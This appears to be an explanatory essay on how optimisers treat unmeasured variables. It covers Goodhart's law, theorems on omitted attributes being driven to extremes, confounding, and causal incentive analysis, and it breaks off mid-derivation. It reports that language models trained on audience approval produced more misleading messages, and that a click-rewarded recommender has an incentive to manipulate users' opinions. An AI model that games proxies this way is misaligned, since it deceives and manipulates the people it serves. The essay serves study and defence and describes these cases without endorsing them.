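# How an optimiser behaves when unmeasured variables affect whether its plan succeeds

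## What does it mean for an unmeasured variable to affect success?

An optimiser is a system that searches through possible actions and picks the one that scores highest on a given objective. Route-finding software does this, and so does a manager who compares budgets on a spreadsheet. The score can only reflect what is in the objective and in the optimiser's data and model, which always leave something out. So a plan with a high score can fail because of something nobody recorded, or do damage that the score doesn't count. Statisticians, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have worked on parts of this problem under different names. It is useful to keep the parts separate, because a method that deals with one kind of missing variable often doesn't help with another.

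### Optimisers, objectives and goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches internally through a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. A bottle cap, the paper's example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser because it does not search. The person who designed the cap is the optimiser. Learning algorithms qualify because they search over a model's parameters, and planning algorithms also qualify. A looser definition is enough for questions about unmeasured variables. It covers any system that searches for the highest-scoring action or policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

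The objective is the quantity that the designer tells or trains the optimiser to increase. The true goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe why people end up optimising something other than the true goal. In their example, a regulator steers a system by deciding which states to permit. The regulator's true goal gives each state s a value G(s), but the regulator knows too little to act on G directly. The regulator instead uses a measurable quantity M(s) and a rule such as "permit only the states where M(s) is at least c". M is a proxy, a measurable quantity that serves as the objective in place of the true goal. The outcome then depends on how well M tracks G among the states that pass the threshold, which may be states that nobody had looked at when they chose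 M.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises the measure or uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart first made this point about monetary policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on how often very large gaps between goal and measure occur.

### An invented irrigation planner

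On an imaginary farm with many fields, a computer program called the planner decides how much water each field gets. Its objective is measured yield, the tonnes of crop that cross the farm's weighbridge at the end of the season. The planner uses old records of how much water the farmers ordered for each field, and what that field then yielded, to build a model that predicts yield from water. It then searches for the watering schedule with the highest predicted yield.

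The owners' true goal is to have both a big harvest and enough groundwater left to keep farming the land. Measured yield is the proxy. The planner has no information on the groundwater level, the pump's condition or the soil quality in each field, and each of these causes a different kind of problem.

### Three roles for a missing variable

Groundwater is an omitted value, meaning that people care about it but the objective does not mention it. Irrigation lowers the water table, but this season's yield does not depend on where the water table ends up, so the planner could predict yield perfectly and still produce a plan the owners would consider terrible. Better yield data would not help, and neither would a gauge in the well if its readings only went into the planner's data. The planner would then predict the falling water table accurately but still score schedules by yield alone. A variable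 can count as unmeasured because it is absent from the data, the model or the objective, and the harm from an omitted value comes from its absence from the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, an optimiser that settles on a final state leaves the attributes missing from its objective at their minimum.

Pump failure is an unmeasured variable that changes what an action achieves. The planner orders heavy watering, the pump seizes, and the field gets no water. This can happen even if the objective is right and the records are accurate. The recorded yields include the weeks when the pump failed, so if it keeps failing at the same rate, the planner's predictions will be right on average and wrong only on particular occasions. If the failure rate changes, perhaps because the planner runs the pump harder than any farmer did, the predictions will be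 wrong on average too. Robotics has the same problem. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) point out in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that engineers frequently train robot controllers in simulators or laboratories that omit rare disturbances and hardware imperfections.

Soil quality causes a problem earlier, in the records. The farmers knew their fields and gave more water to the ones with good soil, which also raises yield by itself. That makes soil a confounder, a common cause of an action and its outcome, which makes the two correlate even where the action has no effect. The heavily watered fields did well in the records, but an unknown part of that success was due to the soil. More seasons of the same records would not help, because they would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

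Confounders appear wherever people had good reasons for their past decisions. Liao and colleagues mention driving, where unrecorded road or weather conditions can affect both how a driver brakes and how likely an accident is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case from language model training, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model, a program that learns to score answers, may then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimising against those scores produces longer answers that are no better.

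A variable's role can change, depending on the question being asked and on how past decisions were made. If the water table falls far enough, the pump will draw air next summer, and groundwater becomes a hidden influence on yield as well as an omitted value. If the farmers used to order less water in years when the old pump was unreliable, the pump's condition affected both their orders and their yields, so it confounds the records just as soil does.

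### Measuring a variable and controlling it

Being able to measure a variable is separate from being able to control it, and a planner can have either ability without the other. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's statistics textbook (2016), makes a similar point about wildfires. Researchers can collect data on the factors associated with wildfires, but they cannot control the weather, so they cannot run an experiment that assigns it at random. The invented farm has an example of each combination.

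| | The planner can change it | The planner cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| **The planner has its value** | Water ordered for a field | Rainfall |
| **The planner lacks its value** | Groundwater level | Soil quality |

Rainfall is the easiest of the difficult cases. The planner cannot stop the rain, but it can order less water after a wet week. It cannot adjust for soil in the same way, so it applies one rule to fields that may need different ones. Groundwater is the most worrying case, because every order for water lowers it and the planner's data do not show the change.

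Small pieces of equipment can change whether a variable is measured or whether it affects success. A pressure sensor on the pump lets the planner detect that the pump has stopped, but doesn't repair it. A standby pump that starts automatically keeps the water flowing without giving the planner a reading.

### Hidden from the designer or hidden from the optimiser

It also matters whether the designer lacks the variable too, or only the optimiser. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where only the optimiser lacks it. In one example, the designer of a clinical decision-support tool may train it on records that include laboratory results, clinicians' notes and socioeconomic details, but rules against discriminatory profiling forbid the live tool from taking some of those details as input.

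On the invented farm, the designer might own an old soil survey while the planner's live feed carries no soil readings. Kim and colleagues show that deleting such a column from the training records generally gives a wrong estimate of what a policy is worth if the column is a confounder, even though the finished planner will never use it. Their method keeps the column for learning and withholds it only from the finished policy. The designer can also estimate how much this restriction lowers the policy's value by comparing the best policy that uses every variable with the best policy that uses only the permitted ones, but this comparison is possible only if the withheld variable was recorded.

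The planner may also have information that the designer overlooks. Suppose it receives readings of the current drawn by the pump motor, a signal the designer included along with a hundred others and never looked at. If worn bearings change the current, the planner may change its orders weeks before a breakdown, and the designer will notice different watering with no visible cause.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes confounding as present when an unmeasured factor influences both a past decision-maker's choice and what happened next. This can happen because the decision-maker had more information than the data contain. The farmers, for instance, knew the soil from years of digging those fields. If they had set their watering by tossing a coin, soil would still have affected yield but not the watering, so it would have been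 a hidden influence but not a confounder. Hospital doctors can also know more than the data contain. Liao and colleagues warn about records that omit the clinical context in which doctors withdrew treatment, for instance because a patient had moved to comfort care (relief of symptoms in place of attempts at a cure). A policy that learns from such records may copy the withdrawals and make unsafe recommendations.

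### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In the graph for the invented farm, one arrow runs from soil quality to watering, because the farmers considered the soil before they ordered the water. A second runs from soil quality to yield. A third runs from watering to yield, and this is the one the planner needs to know about.

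The other two variables sit outside the triangle. Pump failure is on the right, with one arrow into yield and none into watering. Groundwater is below watering, with an arrow from watering into it and no arrows out. The drawing does not show that the owners care about groundwater, and the planner accounts for this only if somebody writes it into the objective.

The graph lets us distinguish two questions about heavy watering. P(Y given X) describes the yields we see among fields that in fact got heavy watering. P(Y given do(X)) describes the yields we would see if someone gave every field heavy watering, whatever its soil. The "do" marks an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell picture an intervention as surgery on the graph that erases every arrow running into the variable and leaves all the others alone.

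On the farm, the surgery removes the arrow from soil to watering, because the planner now sets the water and has no soil readings. The arrow from soil to yield stays. In the old records, a heavily watered field probably had good soil, but under the planner, the amount of water carries no information about soil. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point for sequences of decisions that conditioning on an action brings in information about the hidden confounder, so the observed quantities differ from the interventional ones. Heavily watered fields in the records can therefore make extra water look better than it is, and it may do harm on fields where the farmers had held back for a reason.

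P(Y given X) is still the right quantity for prediction. In the textbook's ice cream example, sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather raises both. Someone who sees high sales can reasonably expect more crime that week, but shutting down every ice cream shop wouldn't change the crime rate. An optimiser goes wrong when it uses P(Y given X) to choose an action.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: seeing, doing and imagining (why did this happen?). Answering a question requires information from the same level or a higher one. "What happens if we double the price?" is a question about doing, so a shop cannot answer it from sales records alone, however many it has.

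The extra information can come from an experiment, or from a graph that someone is prepared to defend. The farm's records alone cannot determine the graph, since a list of waterings and yields fits a graph with the soil arrows as well as one without them. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell caution that, even with the right graph, the do-notation tacitly assumes that intervening has no side effects. That assumption could easily fail on the farm, because farmers who no longer decide on the watering may stop walking the fields and so miss the beetles.

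## Why does optimisation push unmeasured variables to extreme values?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he wrote, the outcome may be very bad. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The planner on the invented farm has no reason to protect the groundwater, so its decisions about yield may push the water table to an extreme, rather than making it drift up in some years and down in others.

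Optimisation pushes unmeasured variables to extreme values because an optimiser can sacrifice them without lowering its score, and can often get something in return that raises it. Indifference alone would not push a variable in any direction.

### Why the optimiser gives up what its objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* formalises this argument in a model and proves it. The model describes the state of the world, s, by a list of L numbers called attributes, each measuring something people care about. The true goal U is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so the model also has a cost function C that rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

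The designer gives the optimiser an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those J. The optimiser then changes the world step by step, moving only between possible states, and brings the objective as close as it can to its highest possible value. The results hold for any search method that meets these conditions.

Theorem 1, that every omitted attribute is at its lower bound if this process settles on a final state, has a short proof:

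1. Suppose that in the final state some omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower k a little. Cost rises with every attribute, so this step leaves some resources unspent.
3. Spend them on raising an attribute j that the objective includes.
4. The new state is possible, and it scores higher, because the objective rises with j and does not depend on k.
5. So the earlier state did not have the highest score, and the optimiser would not have settled there.

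The optimiser compares states by their scores, so if a state with less of attribute k happens to score higher, the optimiser will favour it even if nothing in its model represents k. On the invented farm, suppose the pump can still reach some groundwater, and another cubic metre would still raise the yield of some field. Then the schedule that pumps the extra cubic metre has a higher predicted yield, and a thorough search will find it. The same is true of the next cubic metre, so the planner ends up emptying the well, although it has no data on the well and its objective does not reward emptying it.

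### A worked example

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* illustrates the model with a service that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true goal is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality, which they can measure, in the objective. In the paper's simulation, the true goal rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective contains.

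In the example below, the constraint and the true goal come from the paper, but the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), the lower bound of 0 and the optimiser's route are invented for illustration. Along this route, the optimiser keeps revenue and engagement equal, keeps diversity and well-being equal, and uses the whole budget, so when revenue and engagement are each x, diversity and well-being are each √(50 − x²).

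| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective (sum of the first two) | True goal (sum of all four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every step, while the true goal rises from 16 to 20, the most the constraint allows, and then falls to 14.1. A designer who checked the results early would have found that the optimiser was helping, because revenue and engagement started out scarce and gaining a unit of either reduced diversity or well-being by only a seventh of a unit. By (7, 7, 1, 1), each further unit reduces diversity or well-being by about seven units. The last step in the table takes 1.86 off the true goal, but the optimiser still takes it because it adds 0.14 to the objective.

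### When is the extreme harmful?

Theorem 1 shows where the omitted attributes end up, but that outcome is not always harmful. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. The true goal is x + 2y and the objective is y alone. Optimising y pushes x to its minimum, which is also the best outcome for the true goal, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but is worth twice as much.

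*Consequences of Misaligned AI* deals with harm in Theorem 2. Let u be any level of the true goal, however low. If we ignore the lower bounds for now, the states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u form a set. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u, meaning that it includes its own edge and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that the resources don't allow or that is worth less than u.

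If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective and any value u, the optimiser eventually brings the true goal down to u or lower, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Because the set is compact, one of the states worth at least u scores highest on the objective. From there, the optimiser can make the same exchange as before, lowering an omitted attribute to raise an included one, and reach a state with a higher score. That state must be worth less than u, because it outscores every state worth u or more. An optimiser that keeps going towards the highest possible score therefore ends up in a state worth less than u.

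The paper also proves a converse, that if the condition fails, the optimiser can fully optimise some incomplete objective while the true goal keeps returning to a fixed level or better. Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. If each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less to the true goal relative to the resources it uses, sacrificing everything else for that attribute must eventually harm the true goal more than it helps.

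Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of the harm, partly because it is too weak. The theorem applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. In his main example, two attributes, x and y, cannot go below zero and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true goal is x + y, but the objective is x alone. The optimiser ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so the true goal's value is about 4.25. This is a loss from a start at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), which is worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one is a loss and the other a gain.

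In another way, compactness is too strong, because it rules out every true goal that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If u is at or below that limit, every feasible state is worth at least u, so the set of feasible states worth at least u stretches downwards without end and is not compact. Neth shows how odd this is by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps every value between 0 and 1. The new goal ranks all states as before and the optimiser behaves the same, but the condition now fails. A farm also seems to have a worst case, and its owners could still lose a great deal before reaching it.

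His replacement conditions concern the state where the omitted attributes have reached their minimum. Minimal Balance holds if every best state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. If it holds, Theorem 1 implies that the optimiser misses the best outcome, though the result may still be better than doing nothing. For example, Minimal Balance holds when the start is (2, 2), because the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), but optimising x alone still improves on the start.

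Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than today's state. If so, the optimiser must eventually leave people worse off than when it started. The farm's owners could check this without putting a number on groundwater, by asking whether the farm with an empty well would be worse than the farm they have now, even after the best possible harvest. They don't need a number because, as Neth proves, Actual Balance depends only on how the true goal ranks states.

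Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, a state with diversity at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77 is worth 17.3, more than the starting value of 16. Actual Balance therefore fails for diversity and, by symmetry, for well-being. The optimiser still ends at 14.1 because it drives both to zero. When an objective omits several values, people may be able to tolerate losing any one of them but still be badly harmed by losing them all.

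Neth also distinguishes the loss relative to the best possible state, about 5.9 in the recommendation example, from the loss relative to the start, about 1.9. The designer can use the larger number to judge what better information is worth. If measuring all four attributes and optimising their sum cost less than 5.9, in the same units as the true goal, it would be better than optimising revenue and engagement all the way.

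### Changing the objective along the way

In the worked example, the true goal improved until the state reached (5, 5, 5, 5), so a designer could try to intervene at that point. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* analyses a version of this in which the designer checks the state at regular intervals and either replaces the objective or switches the optimiser off.

The designer's choice depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra value from a little more of the attribute divided by its extra cost. In the worked example, an attribute at level z has sensitivity 1/(2z). At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being. Under Theorem 3, the designer should build the objective from the most sensitive attributes, which are again revenue and engagement. Any small enough change from the current state that raises the score then also raises the true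 goal. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10, so moving resources around no longer helps and the designer should stop.

The guarantee holds only if the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it never lowers an omitted attribute without putting the freed resources into the objective. Otherwise it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The designer must also check often relative to how fast the optimiser changes the world. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute exactly constant, and the designer keeps pairing the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one, the process converges to the best possible state.

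Neth objects that these remedies require the same measurements the designer was unable to make in the first place. The designer has to know how much the true goal would change with each attribute in each state, including the attributes left out of the objective because nobody could measure them. Holding those attributes constant is no easier. A designer who could measure everything would have little reason to use a proxy.

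This is convincing for something like community well-being, which may be impossible to measure, but less so for variables that are merely expensive to measure. The farm's owners may not be able to afford continuous readings from every part of the aquifer, but they could pay a hydrologist to survey it once a year, and that may be enough for them to know when to change the planner's objective. If even that is impossible, Neth suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse, though he warns that the harm may arrive late or have other causes.

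### Objectives that leave nothing out

A natural response is to put every attribute into the objective. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study whether a nearly correct objective is good enough in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call an objective catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives the true goal, on average, to its worst possible level, whatever search method the optimiser uses.

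The simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the objective disagrees with the true values on at most a fraction β of the states. If no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic objective can meet this guarantee exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, which allows one error. A single error is enough because it may give the worst state the top score.

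In the railway example, a program controls two switches as two trains approach. The true values are 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. If an objective gives the crash a score of 1 but scores the other three states correctly, a powerful optimiser will choose the crash every time. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With twenty switches there are over a million, so the designer would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

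The threshold is higher when people consider many outcomes perfect. If the true goal takes at least three different values and m of N states are perfect, a catastrophic objective must score at least m + 1 states wrongly, because it has to score every perfect state too low and a bad one too high. With 99 perfect states in a thousand, that means errors on at least 100 states, or a tenth of the total. Even below the threshold, an objective that mistakenly gives a bad state the top score can leave it tied with perfect states, and some optimisers may pick it.

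Cross and colleagues then return to a world made of attributes, but with an objective that includes all of them and rises with each. The objective is wrong only in how it trades them off. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for any point on the frontier, some objective of this kind leads the optimiser close to that point or to a state people like no better. In their example, a program runs a restaurant with an objective that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it can end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all.

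A wrong weight can do this in the recommendation example too. Suppose the designers add diversity and well-being to the objective, but give each a tenth of the weight of revenue or engagement. The highest-scoring state is then about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), which has a value of 15.5, still less than the starting value of 16. The farm's owners would face the same problem if they included groundwater in the planner's objective at a price far below what it is worth to them.

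These results show that harmful objectives exist among those that pass a test, but not how often training would produce one, which matters a lot for practical conclusions. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that estimating the likelihood would require assumptions about which objectives training tends to produce. Training seems unlikely to produce, by accident, an objective that is right about every state except the crash. Getting the weights wrong is a much more ordinary mistake, so the restaurant is the more worrying example.

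### A trade-off and the power to make it

Russell wrote that optimisers "often" set unmeasured variables to extreme values. The exchange argument shows that this happens only when sacrificing such a variable improves the objective and the optimiser is able to make that trade.

The invented planner cannot change rainfall, and it has no reason to wear out the soil if doing so does not raise this season's yield. Groundwater is at risk because pumping it raises yield and lowers the water table. But crops benefit from water only up to a point, and if every field reaches that point before the well is empty, the best schedule leaves the remaining water in the ground. The model excludes this case by assuming that the optimiser can always turn freed resources into a higher score.

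An optimiser's lack of power over a variable protects that variable less reliably than the absence of a trade-off would, because the optimiser's power can change. If the owners install a deeper pump or let the planner buy water from the neighbours, the planner can affect variables it couldn't before. Neth makes a similar point about outside events, which may stop an optimiser from driving the omitted attributes to their minimum but can't be relied on to do so every time. He also stresses that Theorem 1 describes the long run and gives no rate. A slow optimiser might do useful work for decades before it does any harm.

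An optimiser can also have reasons to keep a variable away from its extremes, for example when a steadier supply of water makes its results more reliable.

Another objection to Russell's remark is that deep learning seems to contradict it. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to improve its score on some measure. The measure usually does not include the size of individual parameters, yet most of them stay moderate. Under a standard way of setting up networks, the average change in a parameter during training even approaches zero as the networks get wider.

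The exchange argument would apply to a network's parameters if people cared about them for their own sake and the network could trade them for a better score without limit. But the argument is about states of the world, such as the level of an aquifer, and the parameters are part of what chooses among those states. A planner whose parameters all have ordinary values can still recommend the schedule that empties the well.

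A better point in the same objection is that a trained network need not pursue the quantity its designers used to train it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was heavily optimised to reduce its errors in predicting text, but it does not seek out text that is easy to predict. We therefore cannot apply Theorem 1 to a trained network as though it pursued that quantity. The theorem applies more directly to a program that uses the network to search for plans. Training can still shift an omitted value, though, by rewarding outputs that have less of it.

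### Language models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this happens when the objective is an audience's approval and the omitted value is truthfulness. They trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each message had a real source, such as a product description or a news article, so El and Zou could check it for invented claims. They used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

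Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two competing messages, gave their thoughts and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the messages. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for disinformation. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but only the audience's choices determined which messages they learned from.

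The results for text feedback are below. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
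| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows. In one case, a trained model wrote that a phone-style watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, while the news article reported at least 78. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts.

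The largest relative increase, 188.6% for Qwen's social media posts, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of messages. For sales messages, the increases amount to three or four extra messages in a thousand. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the run with the 14.0% rise had a 5.9-point gain.

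El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. On average, the gains in win rate were about as large or larger, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Whether approval trades off against truthfulness seems to depend on the audience. This fits the exchange argument better than a general rule that optimisation makes language models dishonest.

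Truthfulness did not go to an extreme either. After training, more than nine in ten messages still passed the check for disinformation or misrepresentation. The training was light, with a single pass through the data, so the experiment gives evidence about which direction an omitted value moves but little evidence about where it would end up. The experiment also mainly compares trained models with untrained ones. A third group, trained on randomly chosen messages, would have helped to show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training itself.

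El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The test didn't measure whether they noticed or minded false claims. El and Zou point out that training on feedback from real people might produce less deception, because people can check claims against what they already know and punish sellers for making them up.

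## What does an optimiser do about hidden factors that threaten its own goal?

The planner on the invented farm ignores groundwater because its score does not depend on it, but a pump breakdown would reduce the yield. If the planner's model includes the chance of a breakdown, a search for the highest expected yield will take that chance into account. The planner can choose a schedule that gives a tolerable yield whether or not the pump fails, check the pump's condition before committing to a schedule, or act on the pump.

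### Hedging, learning and controlling

Suppose a hidden state of the world is equally likely to be good or bad. Action A scores 100 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, while action B always scores 60. The optimiser hedges by choosing B, even if it is not risk-averse, because A averages only 50.

If the optimiser can learn the state first, it chooses A half the time and gets 100, and chooses B the other half and gets 60, so its average rises to 80. The extra 20 is the value of information, the most the optimiser would give up to learn the state before acting. A test that is right four times in five is worth only 10, and one that is right three times in five is worth nothing, because even after a favourable result A would be no better than B.

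If the optimiser can set the state, it makes the state good, chooses A and gets 100, so the value of control is 40. In a problem this simple, control is always worth at least as much as information, because learning the state gives the average of the best results in the two states, while setting it gives the higher of the two.

Both values depend on how likely the optimiser thinks the good state is.

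| Chance of the good state | Best choice without learning | Value of information | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B, worth 60 | 4 | 40 |
| 50% | B, worth 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 60% | A or B, worth 60 | 24 | 40 |
| 90% | A, worth 90 | 6 | 10 |
| 100% | A, worth 100 | 0 | 0 |

Information is most valuable to the optimiser when it expects the two actions to do equally well. An optimiser that is certain the hidden factor is in its good state sees no value in information or control, even if that belief is wrong.

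The optimiser will weigh these gains against the losses each option causes, but only if its objective counts those losses. If learning the state causes a loss of 5 and setting it causes a loss of 30, learning is better, with a net gain of 15 against 10. If the loss from setting the state falls on somebody whom the objective ignores, the optimiser leaves it out and chooses control.

### Reading incentives from a causal graph

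A designer rarely knows the payoffs this precisely. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows what a designer can learn from the arrows of a causal graph without knowing the payoffs. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark one variable as the optimiser's decision and one or more others as its objective. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the optimiser sees that variable before it acts. For problems with a single decision, the paper proves exact graphical conditions for four concepts.

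| Concept | Question about a variable X | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the optimiser score higher if it saw X before deciding? | X carries information about a part of the objective that the decision affects, beyond what the optimiser's other observations and its decision reveal |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy change its decision in response to some change in X? | A path of arrows from X to the decision, ignoring useless observations |
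| Value of control | Would the optimiser score higher if it could choose how X is set? | A path of arrows from X to the objective, ignoring useless observations |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect the score by way of X? | A path of arrows from the decision to X and on to the objective |

An observation is useless if it adds nothing relevant to what the optimiser already sees. Value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because an optimiser cannot see the results of its choice before choosing.

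On the invented farm, rainfall meets the first three conditions because it affects yield and the planner sees it before ordering water. It fails the last because watering does not change the rain. Soil quality has value of information and value of control, but no response incentive, because no arrow leads from it to the planner's orders. Soil moisture meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive because watering raises it and crops need it.

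No arrow runs from groundwater to yield, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive on groundwater, but it may still empty the well. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition. A designer who looked only for variables that the planner has a reason to control would therefore miss the damage. If the objective also counted next year's yield, and a low water table would make the pump draw air, watering this year would affect next year's yield through groundwater. The planner would then have a reason to conserve groundwater, but only as much as next year's crop needed.

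Unlike value of control, an instrumental control incentive requires that the optimiser can influence the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if no move could cause it.

Control can also be useful purely as a way to get better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses a fitness tracker's step counts to recommend how many calories a person should eat. More exercise would improve the person's fitness directly, while better tracker software would improve the recommendation. Dirty gym clothes are worth observing because they reveal exercise that the tracker missed, but there is no point in making them dirty. The paper also warns that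 a diagram may only approximate reality, as when a poker player sneaks a look at cards that the diagram treats as hidden. If observing or controlling a variable would be highly valuable to the optimiser but the diagram doesn't allow it, the designer should check that the real system doesn't allow it either.

By these conditions, an incentive is possible only if the graph contains the required path. Even then, some payoffs create the incentive and others may not, and the graph does not show how strong it is. To apply the conditions, somebody must also know which arrows belong in the graph. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, adds that we can infer some incentives only from a causal model.

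### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues apply their conditions to a program that chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence the user's clicks, so the program may have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. For example, if more emotional users click more predictably, the program may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

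The redesign rewards the program for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. The program still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. Those posts may change the user's opinions, but steering that change no longer raises the reward. This works only if the separate model predicts what the user would have clicked on before seeing the earlier posts. One way to get such a model is to train it on how many clicks each post would receive if offered alone.

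Breaking the path at the other end can also work. Suppose a question-answering system is rewarded for correct predictions, and investors read its forecast that a company will go bankrupt. Their reaction may cause the bankruptcy and make the forecast correct. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, which tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is zero whatever happens, so the system gains nothing by influencing them. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so it can't influence the outcome, and the system is rewarded for a correct prediction once the truth is known.

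*MONA* (2025) applies the same path condition to systems that make a series of decisions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise its total reward over time, can have a control incentive on every later state. The paper's alternative rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. At each step, the agent has a control incentive on the current state and the two current rewards but not on anything later. The agent relies on the overseer's foresight instead of its own long-term planning, so factors the overseer has missed can still spoil the outcome.

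### Why a modest target still rewards control

A designer might try to avoid these problems by asking for less. Suppose the farm's owners tell the planner to aim for exactly 15 tonnes from a field instead of the largest harvest. If v is the yield in tonnes, they could score it as −(v − 15)². A yield of exactly 15 tonnes scores zero, and the score falls as the yield gets further from 15.

Drought, pests and breakdowns make v uncertain, so the planner maximises the average score. Let m be the average yield under some policy, and write v − 15 as (v − m) + (m − 15). Squaring this gives three terms. The average of (v − m)² is the variance of v, and (m − 15)² is a fixed number. The remaining term, 2(v − m)(m − 15), averages to zero because deviations above and below the mean cancel out. So

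expected score = −(variance of v) − (m − 15)².

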